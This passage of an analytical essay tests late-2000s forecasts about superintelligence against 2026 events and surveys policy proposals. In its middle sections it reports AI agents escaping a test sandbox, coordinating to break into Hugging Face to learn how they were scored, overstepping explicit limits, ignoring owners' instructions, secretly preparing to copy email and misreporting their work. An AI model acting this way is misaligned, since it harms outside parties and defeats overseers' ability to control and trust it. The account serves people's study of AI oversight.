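1. *How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research.* Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. *How much capability rises when algorithms improve.* On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, they estimate 6.5. An algorithm that needs half as much computing for the same result is then worth about 4.5 points.
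3. *How much more research gets done for each extra point of capability.* There is almost no direct evidence on this.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. If the first two are 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

They roughly estimated the third number from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

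That makes the product a little under 0.6. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor has the same threshold. At 0.6, AI increases progress from outside sources, such as more researchers, to a bit more than double what it would have been, but it does not keep progress accelerating without those sources.

The true gain over those 16 points was probably less than 9 per cent a point, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it and because research needs more than engineers' time. But 9 per cent is an average, and the gain may have come late. If productivity stayed flat for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they think the return has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration is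 possible in the near future.

Several things could still hold it back. Many improvements in algorithms have helped only at larger scales, so they may need ever more chips to be useful. Researchers also need chips for experiments, however capable their assistants are. Data centres need electricity, money and local acceptance, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

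Two of the economists, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, work at METR. In a July note (METR 2026), they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They also found that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean anything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. Some of the disagreement about whether it has begun is therefore about what the term means, as with Clark and the singularity.

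### Where the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Forecasts still differ widely. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. In a METR study of August 2025, experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert's estimate was 20 per cent and the median forecaster's was 8 per cent. The two predictions are compatible, because an AI system might be able to build its successor but do so no faster than people would have.

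The median date AI researchers gave for an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey of 461 researchers to 2047 in a 2023 survey of 1,714, according to AI Impacts. A shift of 13 years in one year is a reason to take the new date seriously but also to avoid relying on it. The 2047 date is close to the 2050 date from the small, self-selected group that Sandberg and Bostrom polled in 2011.

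The belief that money would make little difference has held up worst of the claims from the late 2000s. Yudkowsky's expectation that a small group of programmers could build the decisive machine also looks wrong so far, since the leading systems have come from companies with enormous numbers of chips. Those who thought machines would outthink people at difficult intellectual work within a few decades were right about a growing part of mathematics and physics, but have yet to be proved right about work in general.

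Hanson's view of the pace has held up well so far. AI has improved over years, in several rival companies at once, and none has left the others behind in a week. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who expected fast growth only after a machine's improvements to itself passed the critical point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this has not happened yet. Kurzweil's date for human-level machines is three years away, and Vinge's forecast period runs until the end of 2030.

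## Whether capable machines keep to their instructions

Writers in the late 2000s disagreed about whether a capable machine would do as it was told. Omohundro predicted that it would resist its owner and gather resources. Hibbard was willing to believe that machines would obey, but worried about whoever gave the orders. Derman and Lanier thought that when a machine seemed to be out of control, some person had been careless or was avoiding blame.

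Nobody could test these predictions in 2008, when no program could carry out a long task in the world by itself. By 2026 companies were selling *agents*, AI systems that use browsers, code and other tools to work through many steps, and the best evidence about how they behave comes from an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. Instead, according to OpenAI's August technical report, they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.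 OpenAI described this as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

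OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were no more than a few per cent of the total. But of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in. The average rate of disobedience can therefore be low even if nearly every agent disobeys in a particular situation.

The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged this limit in their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another justified going ahead by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

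A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and took no part in it. Another blocked a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, saying this would be manipulating a person, although it had probably been hacking too. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

These records correct an early suggestion by Fortune (2026), made in July, that the models might not have thought they were cheating.

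### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR gives more weight to an odder explanation, that they were trying to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out what their flags should be. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not actually running such a check, and the flags they already had would have passed.

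METR had an AI program label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

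The program judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. Most agents had both motives, so METR's account and OpenAI's differ mainly in emphasis.

METR's finding resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot that raises its win counter without playing. The agents also gathered resources, as he had predicted, because passwords and internet access would help with whatever they tried next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do, but the agents were trying to get a passing score.

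Training offers a simpler explanation than a universal drive. OpenAI reviewed the main model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. Omohundro expected such behaviour "unless explicitly counteracted". The agents here had written instructions to stay within limits, but their training had sometimes encouraged them to go outside those limits. The case shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence that the behaviour would appear without encouragement.

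### Whether they tried to stay running

Omohundro's most striking prediction was that machines would try to preserve themselves, but the agents of July 2026 often did the opposite. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that the others would learn something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time.

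This damages Omohundro's argument less than it seems to. If his chess robot has no prospect of winning again, it loses nothing by being unplugged, and if another robot can win the games instead, the first has a reason to pass on what it knows. His calculation does not explain why an agent would help others with *different* tasks. Such help is probably explained by OpenAI having trained its models to work together in some settings.

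The episode did not really test resistance to shutdown either. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something outside had ended their runs, so they had no warning to react to. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it was able to switch the models off. By 23 July it had shut down all known work by that family of models, and it stopped one more version that it found on 29 July.

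The attack took much longer to notice than to stop. It began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI had already closed one route out of the test environment on 5 and 6 July. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another route.

In a cleaner test of Omohundro's prediction, researchers would give one group of agents a task they can finish, warn them partway through that someone is about to stop them, and leave them able to interfere. A second group would get the same warning after finishing the task. If the first group interfered in 20 runs out of 100 and the second in only 1, the unfinished task would be the likely reason. If both groups interfered equally often, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a habit from training would be a more likely explanation.

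### Tests of limits and correction

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how often models overstep explicit limits. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and counted unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. In some tests Astra carried on after being told that anything not listed was off limits. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the limits, then took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had expressly forbidden it.

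AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and said that signs that the environment was simulated might have affected Astra's behaviour. The figures count completed attacks rather than attempts, so part of the rise may reflect greater skill instead of greater willingness.

Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that agents in a separate AISI study took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Cross also counts five cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents under test reached the systems of outside organisations in July and August.

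In October 2026 a research company, Trajectory Labs, deliberately gave agents an impossible task. They had to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and were repeatedly instructed never to stop. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath. Epoch AI opened a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had prepared. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

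Those agents were in one sense very obedient. Someone had told them never to give up, and they followed that instruction by attacking a website without being told to, ignoring limits that a person would have taken for granted.

Ordinary users have had trouble correcting agents too. The security company NewCore found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days, without success, to get into apps on its employees' accounts, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. One owner told the bot four times not to act on its own, but the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to. NewCore sells protection against such behaviour, so its findings need independent checking.

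Correction during training can also go wrong. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour might come from training the model to resist hidden instructions planted by attackers. If so, training meant to make the model safer also introduced a new risk.

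### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

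Jain also described a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Vinge seems to have been right that restraint reduces a machine's ability. He also expected competition to favour more dangerous machines, but OpenAI held this model back despite having several close competitors.

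OpenAI also got faster at detecting problems. In July it had needed more than a week to discover what its agents were doing. On 20 September, an agent from a different model got past a restriction on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. An alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

Other cases took longer to come to light. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists intrusions by OpenAI agents into Australia's public health insurance system, a German coding forum and other targets. It also lists more than 50 occasions when agents posted users' images to photo-sharing sites.

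### How much people were to blame

Derman and Lanier would have found plenty here to support their views. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

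OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* finds that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case of this kind.

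People can also blame machines for ordinary faults. When systems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator failed in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed instead to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

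The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the maker of an AI agent to the owner of a dog that bites someone: "You can't say 'not my fault, the dog went rogue.'" This is a good rule for assigning liability, but an owner can be fully responsible for a dog that disobeyed. Carelessness explains how OpenAI's agents got the chance to attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did so after noting that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI itself attributed the incident as much to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's aims, as to a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

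What the agents wrote is still uncertain evidence of why they acted, because a model's written reasoning may leave out whatever produced its behaviour. At least 96 of the records contained entries that agents had faked, though METR saw only small and obvious trials of this. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that it had lied. The investigators also could not run the model that led the attack, and their remit did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

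Developers say the danger is much lower in normal use. OpenAI calls the July case an outlier and reports that its agents can be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they run with the instructions and software that its customers get. Meta called similar complaints about its Muse agent "isolated incidents", including complaints that it had read private messages.

A 100-fold reduction is valuable, but agents that do enough work will still overstep their instructions often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they do so in 2 per cent of runs without safeguards and 0.02 per cent with them. A company that runs ten million tasks a day would still have 2,000 such runs daily. Most would probably do no harm, but the company would have to catch the ones that did.

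METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

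Of the three predictions, faithful service has held up worst so far, at least among agents under test. That makes Hibbard's obedient robot army look harder to build than he feared, but an owner with bad aims could still do a great deal of damage with agents that obey most of the time. Omohundro was right that machines without human feelings would gather resources and pursue the score, though the July case gives little support to his prediction that they would fight to stay switched on. Much of what happened also depended on mistakes that people can fix, so the next few years should show whether fixing them ends the behaviour.

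| Prediction of the late 2000s | Observed by November 2026 | What would help to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine will resist being switched off (Omohundro) | Some agents gave up their own chances to help others, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed | Whether agents interfere with an announced shutdown more often when their task is unfinished |
| It will gather resources whatever its goal (Omohundro) | Agents collected passwords and access, mostly when their task was impossible | Whether they still do so when they can finish the task without them |
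| It will raise its score instead of doing the job (Omohundro, Yudkowsky) | 97 of 100 sampled attackers appeared to want information about the scorer, or access to it | Whether this disappears in models whose training never rewarded cheating |
| Confinement will not work (Vinge) | Agents left test environments at several companies, some of them badly monitored | Whether agents get out of an environment that outside experts have checked |
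| Machines will serve their owners, for good or ill (Hibbard) | GPT-6 Astra broke limits in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs without the usual safeguards | Independent counts of violations in everyday use, as models become more capable |
| Careless people are the real cause (Derman, Lanier) | OpenAI set impossible tasks, rewarded some cheating and let a run continue after an alarm | Whether violations stop once developers have corrected these mistakes |
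| Large-scale loss of control is unlikely (AAAI panel) | OpenAI lost control of some agents for days, then regained it | Whether people can still stop more capable agents before they do lasting harm |

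## Ban, regulate or build: the policies proposed

In the 2000s, people were still debating whether anyone should build superintelligent machines, and their proposals ranged from abandoning the research to publishing it for everyone. The companies whose agents escaped in 2026 had decided to build long before then.

### Joy's case for giving it up

When Tierney wrote his column, people were still answering Joy's article in Wired, published eight years earlier, in 2000. Joy had asked the same question as Tierney. He quoted Thoreau's remark that we do not ride on the railroad, "it rides upon us", and then asked, "Which is to be master?"

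Bill Joy grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves, so one laboratory accident could spread without limit. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, using materials that are hard to get, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, and anyone could copy the knowledge behind them.

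Joy thought the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies and so "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected two alternatives. In his view, colonising space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Defences would be at least as dangerous as what they defended against. Drexler, for example, had proposed an immune system of tiny machines to protect living things from runaway replicators, and Joy pointed out that it might attack the living things instead.

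Joy modelled his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The United States had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so developing them would mainly help its enemies. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy wanted a similar system of inspection on a much larger scale, covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would get new protection for their trade secrets in return for letting inspectors in. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered badly for it.

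Joy himself saw the main difficulty, which is that inspection gets harder as forbidden work comes to resemble permitted work. Bomb tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, but a computer running a forbidden program looks much like one running a permitted program. His precedent, the 1972 treaty, is also less encouraging than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

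Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that society should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Even if they were inevitable, a ban that delayed a dangerous machine by 30 years would have given people that long to prepare. Hibbard made a better objection in 2005, arguing that as technology in general advances, a forbidden machine takes less equipment to build and so becomes easier to hide. If everyone else obeyed the ban, the world would have no comparable machines to detect or oppose the hidden one.

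Joy's best evidence for stopping early came from the Manhattan Project. Many of its physicists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. When Germany surrendered, some suggested stopping, but the first test was close and the work went on. Joy thought momentum explained this better than the reasons given at the time by Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader. If so, people who plan to stop a project once it becomes dangerous may find that they no longer want to.

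### De Garis's war over whether to build

Hugo de Garis, who was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, expected people to kill one another over Joy's question. *The Artilect War* (2008) summarised his 2005 book of the same name for a workshop at the AGI-08 conference, where Hibbard also spoke.

An "artilect" is an artificial intellect far beyond human level. De Garis estimated that the brain processes about 10^16 bits a second and that a hand-held artilect could process 10^40, a trillion trillion times as many. The artilect estimate assumed that computers would store one bit on each atom by about 2020, which has not happened. He expected people to divide into three camps. *Cosmists* want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty. *Terrans* want to prevent this because artilects might exterminate humanity as pests. *Cyborgs* want to become artilects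 themselves by adding to their brains, and de Garis thought the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

He described the path to war in ten steps:

| De Garis's step | How it holds up |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Molecule-sized robots reveal how the brain works | Nobody has built such robots, and AI has advanced without them |
| 2. Neuroscience and brain-building merge | Engineers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, but improved them mainly with more data and computing power |
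| 3. Artificial brains become the world's largest industry | Plausible, since technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| 4. Scientists develop a theory of intelligence | They still have no such theory, and a war would not need one |
| 5. The machines get more intelligent every year | True so far |
| 6. Political parties form around the question | Politicians argue about AI, but supporters and critics sit in the same parties |
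| 7. Opponents assassinate company heads and burn factories | A few fanatics could do this, but Kaczynski's bombs led to no wider conflict |
| 8. Terrans seize the world government and start killing the other camps | No world government exists, and a movement that strong could outlaw the work instead |
| 9. The Cosmists, forewarned, fight back with their own army | Companies have no armies, so the builders would need a state on their side |
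| 10. Late 21st-century weapons kill billions | Possible in any war between great powers, whatever its cause |

The argument depends on the Terrans' decision to strike first. De Garis thought they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of human lives. If a strike killed five million out of eight billion people, or about 0.06 per cent, it would be worthwhile on this reasoning even if it lowered the risk of extinction only slightly. But he also expected the war to kill billions. If it killed four billion, the strike would have to lower the risk of extinction by 50 percentage points to save as many lives as the war took. De Garis assumed that the Cosmists would read the Terrans' plans and prepare, but he did not consider that the Terrans might see these preparations and decide against a strike.

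He reached his death toll by extending a graph of major wars, from one million dead in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Deaths multiplied by 50 to 100 in the 130 years to 1945, and the same growth over the next 130 years gives 2.5 to 10 billion deaths in a war in 2075. But that curve also gives about 350 million to a billion deaths for a war around 2010, and no war since 1945 has killed anywhere near that many people. Three points are too few to establish a trend, and fear of such losses may be one reason the great powers have avoided fighting one another directly.

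De Garis usually asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they split roughly evenly. He took this as a sign that the war would be especially bitter. Yet he also noticed that most people, including himself, were torn, which makes them unlikely to fight a war of extermination.

De Garis had once considered a less violent outcome. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, reported an interview in which he imagined the Cosmists escaping from a Terran-controlled Earth. Moravec had suggested that machines living in space might leave the Earth alone for a time. That would postpone the Terrans' problem without solving it, since the artilects would keep growing where the Terrans could not reach them.

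De Garis was more convincing about why neither side could stop building intelligent machines. He expected China to overtake the United States, and thought neither country's defence ministry could let the other get ahead. On this view, the most likely war is an ordinary one between rival states that are both building the machines.

### Hibbard's regulated development

Hibbard looked for a "middle path" between a ban and complete freedom. He thought a ban was hopeless, because people want better health, longer lives and less work too much to give them up. He also worried that a ban would provoke a backlash from libertarians, who might then win everyone the freedom to experiment. He opposed that freedom because he considered intelligent machines much more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and society does not allow private experiments with those.

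Hibbard's main rule was that any superhuman intelligence would be legally required to value everyone's long-term life satisfaction, the value he had chosen for machines. People who wanted to move their minds into superior machine brains would have to accept modified values first. He argued that they would still be the same people because they would at first behave as they had before, and that they would gradually unlearn their selfishness.

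Alongside this rule, Hibbard proposed public money for research, so that regulated projects could beat illegal ones, and treaties to extend the regulation and the benefits to other countries. He wanted campaigners to watch the two groups then investing most in AI, financial traders and the military, and to demand regulation as their machines approached human intelligence.

He thought none of this would happen without public pressure, so he called for a movement like those for the environment, consumer safety and weapons control. He expected its politics to be chaotic, because the same machines would give people more time with their families and take their jobs. He advised campaigners to take parents' fears for their children seriously, and to avoid sounding careless about anyone who was not "on the cutting edge of technology".

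The main rule requires an inspector to find out what a machine values, and nobody has a reliable way to do this. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the agents' written reasoning and still could not be certain why the agents had acted. An inspector can check how much computing power a project uses, or whether its model passes a test, but a machine with bad values might also pass. Public funding has the drawback of helping regulated projects reach dangerous abilities sooner.

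Hibbard also wanted a treaty against weapons more intelligent than people, with the bans on chemical and biological weapons as precedents. The treaty would protect the check on rulers that he feared robot armies would remove. But it would be harder to verify than a ban on nerve gas, which inspectors can test for, because an army could make an ordinary drone intelligent by loading new software after the inspectors had left.

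Hibbard took his proposal on wealth from Moravec, who suggested lowering the retirement age in the US Social Security system step by step until it reached birth. Everyone would then draw a pension for life while machines did the work. Hibbard compared this with the official forecasts, in which the system's trustees assumed that productivity growth would fall from the past decade's average of 2.9 per cent a year to 1.7 per cent and stay there. Over 75 years, output per worker would multiply by about 3.5 at the lower rate and about 8.5 at the higher. Under the trustees' assumption, the pension fund would run out by 2042, which led people to propose *raising* the retirement age. Hibbard thought that intelligent machines would make productivity grow far faster than even the higher rate.

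But Social Security gets most of its money from a tax on wages, so a country without wages would have to tax the owners of the machines. The owners could move their machines to another country, which is one reason Hibbard wanted wealth shared internationally.

### Publishing the design

Hibbard's most unusual proposal was to make the designs of advanced AI public. In *Open Source AI* (2008), he compared the people who build such machines to agents who act for others, like elected officials or company directors. Agents can serve their own interests instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Because AI developers' decisions would affect all of humanity, he thought everyone should be able to examine the designs.

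Hibbard also thought that publication would help to find mistakes. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI's intentions would stay friendly as it changed, while the AI researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Hibbard sided with Legg because an intention has to exist in some physical machine. Without a proof, he thought, the next best safeguard was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, it might contain errors, and publication would be the best way to find them.

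In 1989 Hibbard released Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source. His fears about doing so never came true, and the generosity of the program's users surprised him. He admitted that this evidence was only anecdotal. The example also strongly favors openness, because misuse of a program that displays weather data does little harm.

One objection is that a public design helps malicious and careless people as much as anyone else. Hibbard answered that decent, competent people should build AI faster, and that their machines should then stop the dangerous ones. He believed democratic governments had the resources to win the race, and that AI would improve slowly enough for them to react.

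But defenders have to stop every attack, because one success may be enough. If 1,000 groups each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with a published design, the chance of at least one disaster in the first year is about 63 per cent. The good machines would have to prevent nearly all of these attempts, and finding them would require a great deal of surveillance.

Hibbard anticipated the comparison with nuclear secrets. Secrecy about bombs has arguably helped humanity, he wrote, but the elites who hold those secrets gain little by using the weapons, because they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly, by contrast, would become richer and more powerful, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one. This is a strong argument for outside scrutiny, but not necessarily for publication, since inspectors could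 examine a design without posting it online.

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) relied more on the cost of computing. He expected only a few institutions to have the computers needed for the first human-level AI. A villain with the design would still need an enormous machine, which governments could find. Hibbard was now mainly concerned with what companies do in secret, citing Volkswagen, whose emissions software did something different from what the company claimed. He asked how anyone could know that a well-meaning developer working in secret "really is good".

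This reduces the danger of giving careless people a powerful AI, but only while computing stays scarce. It also gives ordinary people less than the 2008 proposal seemed to offer, because they could read the design but not run it. They might not learn much from reading it, either. A programmer can follow Vis5D's code line by line, but the behaviour of a modern AI model depends on billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can find a bad motive by reading them. Outsiders can still test an open model as often as they like, which is an advantage.

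### Leaving it to the researchers

The Singularity Institute wanted to finish the research on Friendly AI before anybody built a powerful machine, because there might not be a second chance. If the first superintelligence was friendly, it could also prevent unfriendly ones from appearing later.

Hibbard doubted that this was a policy. He pointed out that the Institute's leader, Yudkowsky, wanted strict constraints on how people design AI but had expressed contempt for politics, and he asked how anyone would enforce those constraints "if not by the force of government". The alternative seemed to be that the Institute would secretly build a machine that took control of the world before governments or richer competitors could respond. He acknowledged, however, that Goertzel had become the Institute's director of research in 2007 and was leading an open-source project it sponsored.

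Hibbard's question points to the weakness of any plan to do safety research first, which is that a small institute controls only the order of its own work and cannot make anyone else wait. The research might still have been worth doing, because whoever did build the machine could use the results.

The AAAI panel took a milder approach, in which researchers would study the risks and draw up guidelines if needed. People who know a technology can write more sensible rules for it than legislators can, and change them faster. The usual example is the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up guidelines for their own research. But those guidelines had force largely because the US National Institutes of Health made them a condition of its grants. Most leading AI developers are companies that raise their own money, so a scientific society cannot enforce guidelines on them by withholding funding.

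### Limiting the computers

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) proposed a moratorium on faster computer chips to deprive any artificial intelligence of processing power.

Berglas, an Australian computer scientist, thought that controlling the software was hopeless. The human genome would fit on a compact disc, and he calculated that the part responsible for the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and people might be only about 0.01 megabytes. If so little information makes so much difference, a small team anywhere might complete an intelligent program with a few clever ideas. Chips would be easier to control, because making them takes huge investments, very pure silicon and extremely precise machinery that small teams don't have.

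He cited restrictions on nuclear fuel as a precedent. A crude atomic bomb is relatively easy to build with enough plutonium, and the world is safer because plutonium is hard to get. He asked whether anyone would welcome a cheap, safe car that ran on plutonium. He thought people could do nearly everything useful on a 10-megahertz processor with one megabyte of memory, about the power of a desktop computer in 1990. The main loss would be video games, and he did not think better graphics were worth the annihilation of humanity.

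Berglas recognised that existing computers might already be powerful enough, especially if somebody linked many of them together, so he wanted to destroy fast processors as well as stop the production of new ones. But people could still get around a limit on individual chips by linking slow ones, because a thousand slow processors can do much of the work of one that is a thousand times faster. Developers now train their models on many thousands of chips at once, so a useful limit has to apply to the chips' combined computing power.

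Recent proposals would also restrict computing power. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* compares it to uranium, as Berglas had, and claims that a cap would leave 99 per cent of useful AI development untouched. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that supports a book on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests that nobody should own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had more than 200,000 times that many at the end of 2025.

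Yudkowsky also came to support limits, and by 2023 he wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on computing power. The ceiling would have to fall over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips. He thought governments should be willing to enforce the limits with airstrikes on rogue data centers, as DatacenterDynamics reported in *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

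If the number of chips needed falls to a third each year, a ceiling that starts at 100,000 chips drops to eight within nine years. Inspectors would then be looking for equipment that fits in a cupboard. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips to experiment with, so the ceiling might last longer, but it would still only delay the danger. Berglas claimed only that his own proposal might delay annihilation "by a few decades or centuries".

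### Treaties between rivals

Nearly all these proposals lead to a treaty, because a country that limited its own chips would fear that others had not. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) considered the objection that regulation must fail because countries compete, as they had over nuclear weapons. He examined how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) listed some differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A small lead in AI research could produce an enormous military advantage. The research carries a high risk of accidental catastrophe. A treaty on software would be harder to verify and enforce than one on bombs. They concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate.

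Whether two rival states gain from jointly halting work on superintelligence can depend on the risk of catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each state values sole possession of superintelligence at 100, falling behind at 0, a joint halt at 50 and a catastrophe at −100. If both race with equal chances of winning and no risk of catastrophe, each can expect 50, the same as from a halt. If racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each can expect only 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is 30 less than from a halt.

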